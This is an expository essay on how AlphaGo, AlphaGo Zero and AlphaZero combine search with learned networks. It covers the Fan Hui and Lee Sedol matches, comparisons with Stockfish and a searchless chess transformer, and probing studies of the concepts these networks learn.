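AlphaGo combined its policy and value networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. At each step down the tree, a simulation took the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the move's average value in earlier simulations and u is proportional to P / (1 + N). P is the probability the policy network gave the move, and N is the number of earlier simulations that tried it.

- Q is the average result of the simulations that have already gone through the move, between −1 and +1.
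- N is the number of those simulations.
- P is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- u is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few trials.

In full, u = c × P × √T / (1 + N), where T is the total number of simulations for all moves from that position and c is a constant, set to 5 for the Fan Hui match. Suppose that a position has two sensible moves and has had 100 simulations:

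| Move | P | N | Q | u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.30 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Move A has the better record, and the policy network gives it a higher probability, but the next simulation goes to B because B has been tried only a quarter as often. B's bonus shrinks as it is tried more, so if it keeps averaging 0.20, the search returns to A after three more simulations.

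The older rule of Kocsis and Szepesvári also favours moves that have been tried less often, but it treats all such moves alike. AlphaGo's rule favours them more strongly when the policy network gives them a higher probability. If the network had given B a probability of 0.10 and A 0.90, B's total would have been 0.44 and A's 0.96, so the simulation would have followed A.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, v, and the rollout policy plays the game to the end, giving a result, z, of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The score is (1 − λ) × v + λ × z, with λ set to 0.5, so each counts for half. If the value network estimates +0.4, a 70 percent chance of winning, and the rollout ends in a loss, the score is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The score then counts towards Q for every move on the path.

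AlphaGo finally plays the move with the most simulations. If a different move has the highest Q, it searches for longer first.

Silver and colleagues found that the policy network trained to imitate human players worked better inside the search than the stronger network trained through self-play. They suggest that human players choose a variety of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on a single best move. A search needs several candidates to compare, so a network that strongly favours one move is less useful. The self-play network still contributed indirectly, because its games provided training data for the value network.

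### Testing the parts

DeepMind ran a tournament in which every program had about five seconds a move. AlphaGo, on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it still won 77 percent of games against Crazy Stone, 86 percent against Zen and 99 percent against Pachi. However, AlphaGo had more hardware. All the programs ran on the same type of machine, but AlphaGo used 48 processors and 8 GPUs, while Crazy Stone used 32 processors and Zen only 8.

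The researchers also tested AlphaGo with parts removed to measure how much each contributed. One version replaced the policy network with a simpler predictor that used small patterns to assign probabilities to moves.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
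| No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| Yes | No | No (no search) | 1517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1457 |

With the policy network, AlphaGo could beat every other program using either way of scoring positions. Rollouts alone did somewhat better than the value network alone, even though the value network was more accurate on expert games. This is probably because a search averages thousands of rollouts, so their random errors matter less than they do when scoring a single position.

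The version of AlphaGo that used both the value network and rollouts won at least 95 percent of its games against each version that used only one. Silver and colleagues explain that the two methods have different weaknesses. The value network estimates how a game between strong players would end, but the estimate can be wrong. A rollout gives an exact final score, but for a game between weak players. When the two methods make different mistakes, averaging their results cancels some of the error.

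### The match against Fan Hui

DeepMind played Fan Hui on 5–9 October 2015 with a larger version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines, using 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. This version won 77 percent of its games against the single-machine version.

AlphaGo and Fan played ten games, of which only the five formal ones counted, as agreed beforehand. Each side had an hour plus three periods of 30 seconds in the formal games. AlphaGo won all five, the first by 2.5 points and the rest when Fan resigned. In the five informal games, the players had only the 30-second periods, and AlphaGo won 3–2. The 5–0 score therefore makes the match look more one-sided than it was, though a professional's results in very fast games are a poor guide to how well they play with time to think.

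DeepMind also used the ten games to rate AlphaGo against human players. It took Fan's existing Elo rating of 2908 as the reference point and added all ten results to the tournament. The large version was rated 3140, a lead of 232 points, which is about what eight wins in ten would suggest. This comparison with people was based on games against one opponent in one week, while the comparisons with other programs were based on hundreds of games.

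In one informal game, Fan answered one of AlphaGo's moves with a different reply from the one its search had predicted. Reviewing the game later, he said he preferred the predicted reply.

### Fewer positions than Deep Blue

According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. It compensated by choosing positions more intelligently and scoring them more precisely, which they called "an approach that is perhaps closer to how humans play".

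AlphaGo scored about 60,000 positions a second, roughly 2,100 times fewer than Deep Blue's match average of 126 million. But each evaluation took much more computation, and the count leaves out the positions that rollouts passed through on the way to the end of the game. At 2 microseconds a move, 1,202 processors doing only rollouts could have played through 600 million positions a second, several times Deep Blue's average. The real number was probably much lower, because the rollouts had to keep pace with the rest of the search.

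Leaving these positions out is reasonable because AlphaGo scored only the final board of each rollout. The comparison shows only that AlphaGo was more selective, not that it did little computing. After AlphaGo had won two games against Lee, *Go wins for Google AI program* (Banks, 2016) credited "the brute force of computation", which was right only in the loose sense of the phrase.

### Five games against Lee Sedol

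The match took place in Seoul on 9–15 March 2016, with a prize of $1 million. According to *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), there was no handicap, each player had two hours plus three 60-second periods, and White received 7.5 points for moving second. In DeepMind's internal games, the new version of AlphaGo won more than half the time even when it gave the October version a handicap of three or four stones, though results between versions of one program can exaggerate how much better it will do against people.

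| Game | Date | Winner | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | AlphaGo | Lee attacked aggressively in complex fighting, and the game stayed close |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | Lee played safe; AlphaGo played move 37 |
| 3 | 12 March | AlphaGo | Lee started an all-or-nothing fight and lost it |
| 4 | 13 March | Lee | Lee played move 78, and AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves |
| 5 | 15 March | AlphaGo | A close game until near the end; Lee resigned after 280 moves |

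Lee changed his approach from game to game. The professional Yoo Changhyuk, commenting on the second game, said Lee had tried to unsettle AlphaGo with difficult moves in the first and then done the opposite. Michael Redmond, an American professional who commentated on the match, thought Lee did not return to his own style until the third game. AlphaGo won all three, so its lead did not come from a weakness in just one of Lee's styles of play.

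### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players call this a shoulder hit, and they rarely play it so far from the edge. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place.

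After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Estimates of this kind are what the imitating policy network produces. In the search rule, such a low P all but removes the bonus. With the settings from the Fan Hui match, an untried move with P = 0.0001 would have a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 simulations of the position and 0.5 after a million. (AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them, and the settings may have changed by March, so this gives only the scale.)

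AlphaGo is therefore very unlikely to have chosen move 37 because its policy network recommended it. To collect the most simulations with almost no bonus, a move has to keep returning better results than the alternatives. The search got those results by playing on past move 37 and scoring the resulting positions with rollouts and a value network trained on self-play. This is an inference from the design, since Google's post gives the probability but not the scores of the other moves. It explains how a program whose first suggestions came from human games could play a move that people almost never would.

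Later analysis supports AlphaGo's shoulder hit. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a newer Go program, which would have played the same move after one other exchange of moves.

Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was "based on probability calculation" and "merely a machine", but changed his mind when he saw the move. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he concluded in the statement, which Google DeepMind still displays.

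Lee was right at first to describe AlphaGo's method as calculating probabilities, but move 37 led him to give up the assumption that such calculation could not produce a creative move. Professionals initially took the move for a mistake and then learned from it. That is a reasonable test of creativity in a Go move, although it does not show whether AlphaGo understood what it was doing.

Lee (2024) makes a weaker argument in *8 years later*, that AlphaGo has to be creative, "not just calculative", because the number of possible Go positions is enormous. That number shows only that no program can examine every position. The same is true of chess, so by this reasoning Deep Blue would have been creative too.

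### Move 78

In the fourth game, AlphaGo again had Black and held a strong position for the first half. Lee took territory early and let AlphaGo build up a large area of influence, planning to invade it later. On move 78 he placed a stone in the middle of that area. AlphaGo answered badly on move 79 and never recovered.

Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo had made a mistake on move 79 but thought it was doing well until it realised its error on move 87. NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes both the tweet and his correction. By "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network, which was about 70 percent at move 79 and "dived" on move 87. So for eight moves, AlphaGo chose its play using a badly wrong estimate of who was ahead.

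Google reported the same probability for move 78 as for move 37, 1 in 10,000, which helps to explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for it. Before the opponent moves, the search runs most of its simulations on the replies it predicts. Once the opponent has played, AlphaGo keeps the part of the tree below that move and discards the rest. That part is already large after a predicted reply, but after a reply to which the policy network gives a very low probability, AlphaGo has to start its search almost from the beginning.

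That cannot be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo could search the new position before it played move 79 and before every later move. Its scoring must also have been wrong. The value network was trained on self-play games, which may have contained few positions like this one, and the rollout policy used only small patterns, so it could easily miss the one correct answer in a long fight. Averaging their scores does not help when both are wrong in the same way. The next day, Garlock (2016) reported in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that the DeepMind team was still trying to understand what had gone wrong.

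On the day of the game, Redmond called the move brilliant and said it had enabled Lee to win. By the next day he had gone through the position carefully and was convinced that the move didn't work. If he was right, AlphaGo had a good answer and failed to find it.

In 2019 Lee also attributed his win to a "bug", and said that move 78 was not one "that should be countered straightforwardly", according to The Jakarta Post's *Go grandmaster says computers cannot be defeated* (2019). In a longer version of the remark, in Neowin's *One of the biggest Go players retires*, he added that the Chinese program Fine Art still had the same sort of bug and that its losses came "in a strange way". A bug usually means a mistake in the code, but AlphaGo's fault seems to have been a gap in what its networks had learned, which is harder to find and correct.

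He went further at an event in Seoul for the match's tenth anniversary. The Korean newspaper report *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어”* (김, 2026) says he would never have played the move against a person and that his only aim was to cause a bug in AlphaGo, by his own account. (The report gives the move's number as 68, evidently a misprint.) He said it was the only time he had deliberately played against his own principles. He was recalling this ten years later, but at the time he had also talked about looking for weaknesses. DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* reports that he had found AlphaGo had more difficulty with Black and responded badly to unexpected moves.

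The evidence for the first idea was thin, since AlphaGo had also played Black in the second game and won. The fifth game could not test it because Lee played Black. Lee had some support for the second idea. Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo's move 48 looked to Redmond like a mistake similar to the one in the fourth game, but this time AlphaGo played very well afterwards and won.

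## How much of the strength is search, and how much is learned judgement?

AlphaGo's self-trained policy network beat Pachi in 85 percent of games without looking ahead, so AlphaGo's strength did not come from search alone. How much search and learned judgement each contributed is harder to determine, because the program combined several networks with rollouts and some hand-written Go knowledge. DeepMind's next Go program, AlphaGo Zero, had a single network and a simpler search, and DeepMind measured its strength with and without search.

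### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero had started from random play and learned without any human games. For any position, its network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search is almost the same as AlphaGo's, but it uses the network's estimate to evaluate each new position, without rollouts.

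Training repeats a loop:

1. The program plays games against itself, and at every move the current network guides a search of 1,600 simulations.
2. The program picks its move according to how many simulations went through each one.
3. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's, and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.

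Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.60, move B 0.30 and all other moves together 0.10. The search then sends 400 simulations through A, 1,100 through B and 100 through the rest, because the positions after B turned out better. The search's probabilities are each move's share of the simulations, or 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards these, so in similar positions it will give B a higher probability before any search.

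Training reduces (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty for large weights. As in AlphaGo, v is the network's estimate and z is the result, while p is the network's probability for a move and π is the search's. In the example, counting the other moves as one, the second term is 1.10. It would fall to its minimum, 0.78, if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. If the network had estimated +0.2 and the player won, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

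The search supplies the answers that the network learns to predict, and a better network makes the next search stronger. A network with random weights gives the search no useful guidance, but the rules still give an exact result when a game ends. Reliable learning presumably starts with positions near the end, where the simulations reach finished boards, and spreads backwards from there.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the same match conditions, using 4 tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks) while its opponent used 48.

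For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. It was slow to learn ladders, although human beginners learn them early. AlphaGo's programmers had supplied that knowledge to the earlier program.

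### With and without search

A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. DeepMind then held a tournament with five seconds a move:

| Program | Chips | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| Version that beat Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
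| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | not given | 3,055 |

Without search, the network played its most probable move. It was rated only 89 points below the program that had beaten Fan Hui, and should win more than a third of its games against that program. Fan himself was rated 2,908, so the network alone was roughly at the level of a professional, though still almost 700 points below the version that beat Lee.

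Search added 2,130 points. At the speed Silver and colleagues report for training, five seconds allows about 20,000 simulations, so the gain comes from a fairly long search. The figure is probably somewhat inflated, as gaps between related programs often are.

Only differences between Elo ratings mean anything, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, so 3,055 points for judgement and 2,130 for search can't be read as shares of about 60 and 40 percent. The two also depend on each other. At the start of training, AlphaGo Zero ran the same kind of search with a random network and played at random. The search adds 2,130 points only when this particular network guides it, and the network got its judgement by learning to predict the results of searches.

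Another experiment kept the search and the training games fixed and changed only the network's design. Replacing AlphaGo's type of network with a newer one from image recognition added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more, partly because the merged network ran faster. Better judgement therefore added more than 1,000 points with the same five seconds to search.

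### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Go might have been a special case, because it had no good hand-written evaluation function for a learned one to compete with, whereas chess programmers had been improving theirs for decades. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, with separate training for each game.

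AlphaZero's chess opponent was Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. At the time, Stockfish worked much as Deep Blue had, with alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. With a minute for each move, that is 4.8 million positions for AlphaZero and 4.2 billion for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72.

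Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the match conditions in a statement that Doggers printed in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it decide when to spend extra time, but that work was useless when every move got exactly a minute. DeepMind had also used a year-old version, run it on far more search threads than anyone had properly tested, and given it too little memory for storing results. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had a supercomputer while Stockfish was basically running on his laptop, but he was confusing training with play. AlphaZero had trained on thousands of chips but played on one machine with four, and Stockfish had 64 threads.

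DeepMind changed the conditions for the peer-reviewed version, which appeared in *Science* in December 2018:

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores, as in the engine championship |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
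| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 percent. Counting a draw as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64 to 57 percent, and its lead shrank from about 100 Elo points to about 50. AlphaZero still won clearly. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that it also beat a newer Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won even when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

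These matches show that a program can play better chess while examining a thousand times fewer positions. As with AlphaGo and Deep Blue, it remains unclear which program did less computing. The hardware makes this hard to compare, since Stockfish cannot run on TPUs and AlphaZero is designed for them. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", partly as praise, because two such different machines had both reached superhuman strength.

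### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind later removed the search entirely. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to judge chess moves. It had 270 million weights. The team took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. The transformer learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move, usually about 30, and plays the one with the highest score, without examining any reply.

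The transformer reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the transformer a chance to spoil its win. The two groups of players seldom meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. The transformer also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably.

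The games also involved some search. In overwhelmingly won positions, the transformer could switch between plans, since several moves looked equally good and it had no memory of which plan it had started. When its five best moves all scored above 99 percent, the team checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish also rated them as winning, played Stockfish's choice. This affected only positions that were already won, but the transformer had sometimes failed to win them by itself.

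The same paper includes a tournament with other programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. In the table, "policy" and "value" mean that the program chose moves using only that output of its network. These ratings come from the tournament, so they are not comparable with the Lichess rating against people.

| Program | Policy, no search | Value, no search | 400 simulations a move |
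|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The 270-million-weight transformer scored 2299, and Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds per legal move, scored 2711. In chess, a search of 400 simulations added between 440 and 690 points. That is much less than the 2,130 points that search added in Go, but the chess search was much shorter, and frequent draws compress chess ratings. Leela's value network without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network made up for almost all of the benefit of that search.

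On 10,000 chess puzzles, in which every move in the sequence has to be right, the transformer solved 95.4 percent and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6 percent. *Stop Regressing* (2024) traced part of this success to a training method that gives partial credit for near misses. Before that change, a network of the same size had beaten AlphaZero only when AlphaZero did not search.

The transformer learned its judgement from Stockfish, a program that searches and would have needed about 24 years to label the positions on one processor. The experiment therefore shows only that a network can learn much of what search finds, not that anyone could have reached this level without search. The network did not learn all of it, and Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger one would. They also stress that their programs are too slow for engine tournaments.

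*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, aimed for playing strength, whereas Ruoss and colleagues had wanted to see how well a network could copy a search. Leela's transformers were stronger than Ruoss's networks of similar size and needed less computation. In one example, a 240-million-weight network finds the only drawing move in a "fortress", a position where the weaker side can shut the stronger one out, and correctly scores the position as a draw. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used Stockfish 17, which does search, to train another searchless network, so its training still depended on search.

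Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that OpenAI trained mainly on text and released in 2023. It was rated 1755 against programs on Lichess and solved 66.5 percent of the puzzles. This is respectable club-level chess, though well below the specialised networks. We can't infer much about current language models from one this old.

### What today's engines do

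The strongest chess programs kept using fast search after AlphaZero. On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its alpha-beta search, where it scores positions in place of the hand-written evaluation function. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions that Stockfish had searched to moderate depth. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". A move changes only a few squares, so the program can update part of the calculation and keep the rest, and the network runs well on an ordinary processor.

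According to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, the network halved Stockfish's speed to about 50 million positions a second, but the program still gained 100 Elo points. Doggers reported a gain of 130 points for Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The developers deleted the hand-written function in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to project documentation quoted in a Lichess forum post. This is the cleanest comparison of learned and hand-written judgement in chess, because both worked inside the same search.

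Stockfish has shown that alpha-beta search can work with a neural network if the network is fast enough. AlphaZero's success had seemed to suggest otherwise. In the 2017 AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues noted that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had never kept up with faster programs that used hand-written evaluations, and they suggested why networks worked better with Monte Carlo tree search. A network's scores are sometimes badly wrong. Monte Carlo tree search averages many scores, so these errors tend to cancel out, while alpha-beta looks for extreme scores and can let one error decide the move. Plaat recalls that before 2013, researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games at all.

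Since then, Stockfish's search and learned judgement have both grown. Stockfish 18 has a new network design and can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, about four times Deep Blue's average in 1997. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over Stockfish 18. Leela Chess Zero, which searches far fewer positions with a much larger network, was Stockfish's opponent in most of the engine tournament finals that the Stockfish project reported in 2023. Both programs rely on search and learned judgement, but in different proportions. Their development has also overlapped, since part of the improvement in Stockfish 14's evaluation came from a collaboration with the Leela team.

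### Did brute force only move into training?

One answer is that the brute force is still there, but happens before the match, during training. Romstad made a version of this point in 2017, when he called AlphaZero's "4 hours of learning", the time it needed to overtake Stockfish, highly misleading given the hardware behind it. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 TPUs, so the same work would take one TPU 20,000 hours, or more than two years.

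The number of games was large as well:

| Program | Self-play games | Simulations a move | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | 1,600 | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 800 | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 800 | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 800 | 34 hours |

(The AlphaZero rows are from the 2017 preprint. For the *Science* paper, DeepMind trained the Go version for 13 days.)

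AlphaZero's chess training involved surprisingly little brute force compared with Deep Blue if one counts positions examined, the measure commentators used in 1997. At about 80 ply a game, its 44 million training games contained about 3.5 billion positions. With 800 simulations at each, AlphaZero evaluated roughly 2.8 trillion positions in all. Deep Blue, at its average speed in the 1997 match, would have examined that many in a little over six hours. The estimate is consistent with the 5,000 chips used in training, since 40 milliseconds a move implies about 4,300 searches running at once for nine hours.

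Counting computation gives a different result, because each of those evaluations is a pass through a large network. AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 5,000 TPUs, which would take about 11,250 hours, or 15 months, on the four-TPU machine it played on. In the 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it had around 3,200 hours of thinking time. Training therefore used about three and a half times as much computation as AlphaZero had available in the match, not counting any that DeepMind used on earlier experiments. The training does not have to be repeated for later matches.

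The reply also assumes that training can stand in for search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far this is true in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved them at many stages of training, and had them play while searching 1 to 512 positions per move.

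On the 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation needed about one-fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength. If a program needs to search 64 positions a move, one with ten times the training should need about four. Once the search is down to a single position, more training can't reduce it further. Each tenfold increase in training computation also added about 500 Elo points, until play became perfect. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

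Jones had not expected computation in training and computation during play to be so easy to exchange, because a search during play only has to solve the position on the board, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up. His result supports the reply to the extent that the two are partly interchangeable. But he measured this on small boards, where his programs reached perfect play in hours on one graphics processor, and the same rate of exchange may not hold for Go or chess.

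Romstad was right that DeepMind did an enormous amount of computing in advance, so the reply is true if "brute force" loosely means heavy computation of any kind. But the training games used the same selective search as the matches and examined a tiny fraction of the game tree, so the reply is false in the strict sense of full-width search.

The word "only" is more misleading, because it implies that a trained network stores search results and looks them up during play, a little like Block's conversation machine. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer could not have worked that way. It was trained on about 57 estimates for every weight, too many to memorise. A table of stored results would have covered only the 1.33 percent of puzzles that started from a position in the training data, but the transformer solved 95 percent of the puzzles.

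## Do the networks understand the games they win?

Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer had learned more than a list of stored answers. Whether that counts as understanding depends on what understanding requires. If it requires consciousness, as Searle held, no experiment on a network's play can settle the question. Chess teachers use the word without deciding whether it requires consciousness. To find out whether a pupil understands pins (a pinned piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it), a teacher checks whether the pupil notices them, takes them into account when choosing a move, and can handle one that was not in the lesson. She may also set up a strange position to see whether the pupil has learned the idea or only what the usual examples look like.

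Researchers have run similar checks on game-playing networks. The networks do fairly well on most of them, but strange positions have caused serious trouble.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

A network trained on human games could pick up human ideas by imitation. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in its chess network, without the tree search. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007.

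The team defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Most were more complicated. They took king safety, mobility, threats and other components from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, and wrote 116 more themselves.

AlphaZero's network passes each position through 20 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. For each concept, the team tried to calculate its value with a weighted sum of one layer's activations, called a probe. They fitted the weights using up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, so the probe used only a small part of the layer. They tested it on 30,000 other positions. They repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved throughout training, which gave them a rough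 picture of when and where each concept appeared.

For most concepts, the probe was scored by r², which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the study, reports that r² for Stockfish's total score was very low early in training. By step 64,000 of a million, it was above 0.75 after ten layers, which means the probe's squared errors were less than a quarter of what always guessing the average would give.

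The team also worked in the other direction, predicting AlphaZero's own evaluation from the human concepts and recording which ones mattered. Together with the probes and the network's preferred openings, this gives a timetable:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to predict AlphaZero's evaluation |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict it, weakly at first |
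| 10,000–30,000 | AlphaZero learns most of what it will learn about material |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard opening moves replace a nearly even spread over all moves |
| About 32,000 | Probe scores for many concepts start to rise quickly |
| After 128,000 | The values of the pieces settle close to those in chess textbooks |

Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied games between versions saved at different stages of training. The version from step 32,000 had beaten the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games, which he attributed to the earlier version's crude grasp of material. The version from step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss, and he thought the main difference was king safety. His judgments, based only on the play, matched the probes and the evaluations, which had also put material first and king safety later.

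AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those of human players, however. In the earliest recorded games, players nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and later players gradually adopted a wider range of first moves. AlphaZero began with all twenty first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Separate training runs also settled on different openings. In one position that grandmasters have argued over for decades, two runs gave a move called the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90 percent, and two others gave it less than 8 percent. Yet concepts developed in much the same way across runs. The most likely explanation is that the rules of chess make material and king safety worth learning, while chance determines the choice between two equally good openings.

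### What a probe can show

A probe's success is easy to overrate. The arrangement of the pieces already determines whether a player can capture the queen, so no network can add that information. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which contains all the information in the original although nobody can see it. When a weighted sum can't recover the fact from the raw board but can recover it from a later layer, the network has converted the information into a form that is easy to read.

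The network may still not use a concept that a probe can detect. Stockfish's imbalance measure, for instance, scores the mix of pieces on the two sides. Probes could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation. A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. A probe for king safety might instead be counting the defenders near the king, and testing it on new positions would not reveal this if the two usually go together there as well.

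Researchers normally test for a cause by changing one thing and seeing what happens, but chess makes that hard. Suppose a queen is under attack and pinned to its king. Moving the queen to safety stops the opponent from capturing it but also puts the king in check, and either could change the network's output. Researchers can alter the network's activations instead of the position, but this may produce a combination that the network has never encountered and make its output meaningless. McGrath and colleagues therefore claimed only a correlation between human concepts and what happens inside the network.

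*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a less reassuring result for the grandmaster-level transformer from Ruoss and colleagues' experiment. The researchers could identify human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations".

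Probes of AlphaZero showed similar drops for threats and material, and McGrath and colleagues offered a more mundane explanation. Later layers may use the information and then discard it, as someone adding a column of figures no longer needs the carried digits once the total is written down. They may also keep it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. If so, human concepts could still be steps towards the move, even though the final layers do not contain them in a recognisable form.

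The transformer's drop in strength at Chess960 is harder to explain away. It falls from grandmaster level to near amateur level in this variant, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start but keeps nearly all the other rules of chess. Control of the centre still matters in Chess960, so a player who understood it should keep much of the benefit. Some loss is natural, since human masters can't use their opening knowledge either, but a drop of that size suggests that much of the transformer's skill depends on familiar arrangements of pieces.

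### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts that people had already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Their main example of such knowledge from another game was AlphaGo's move 37.

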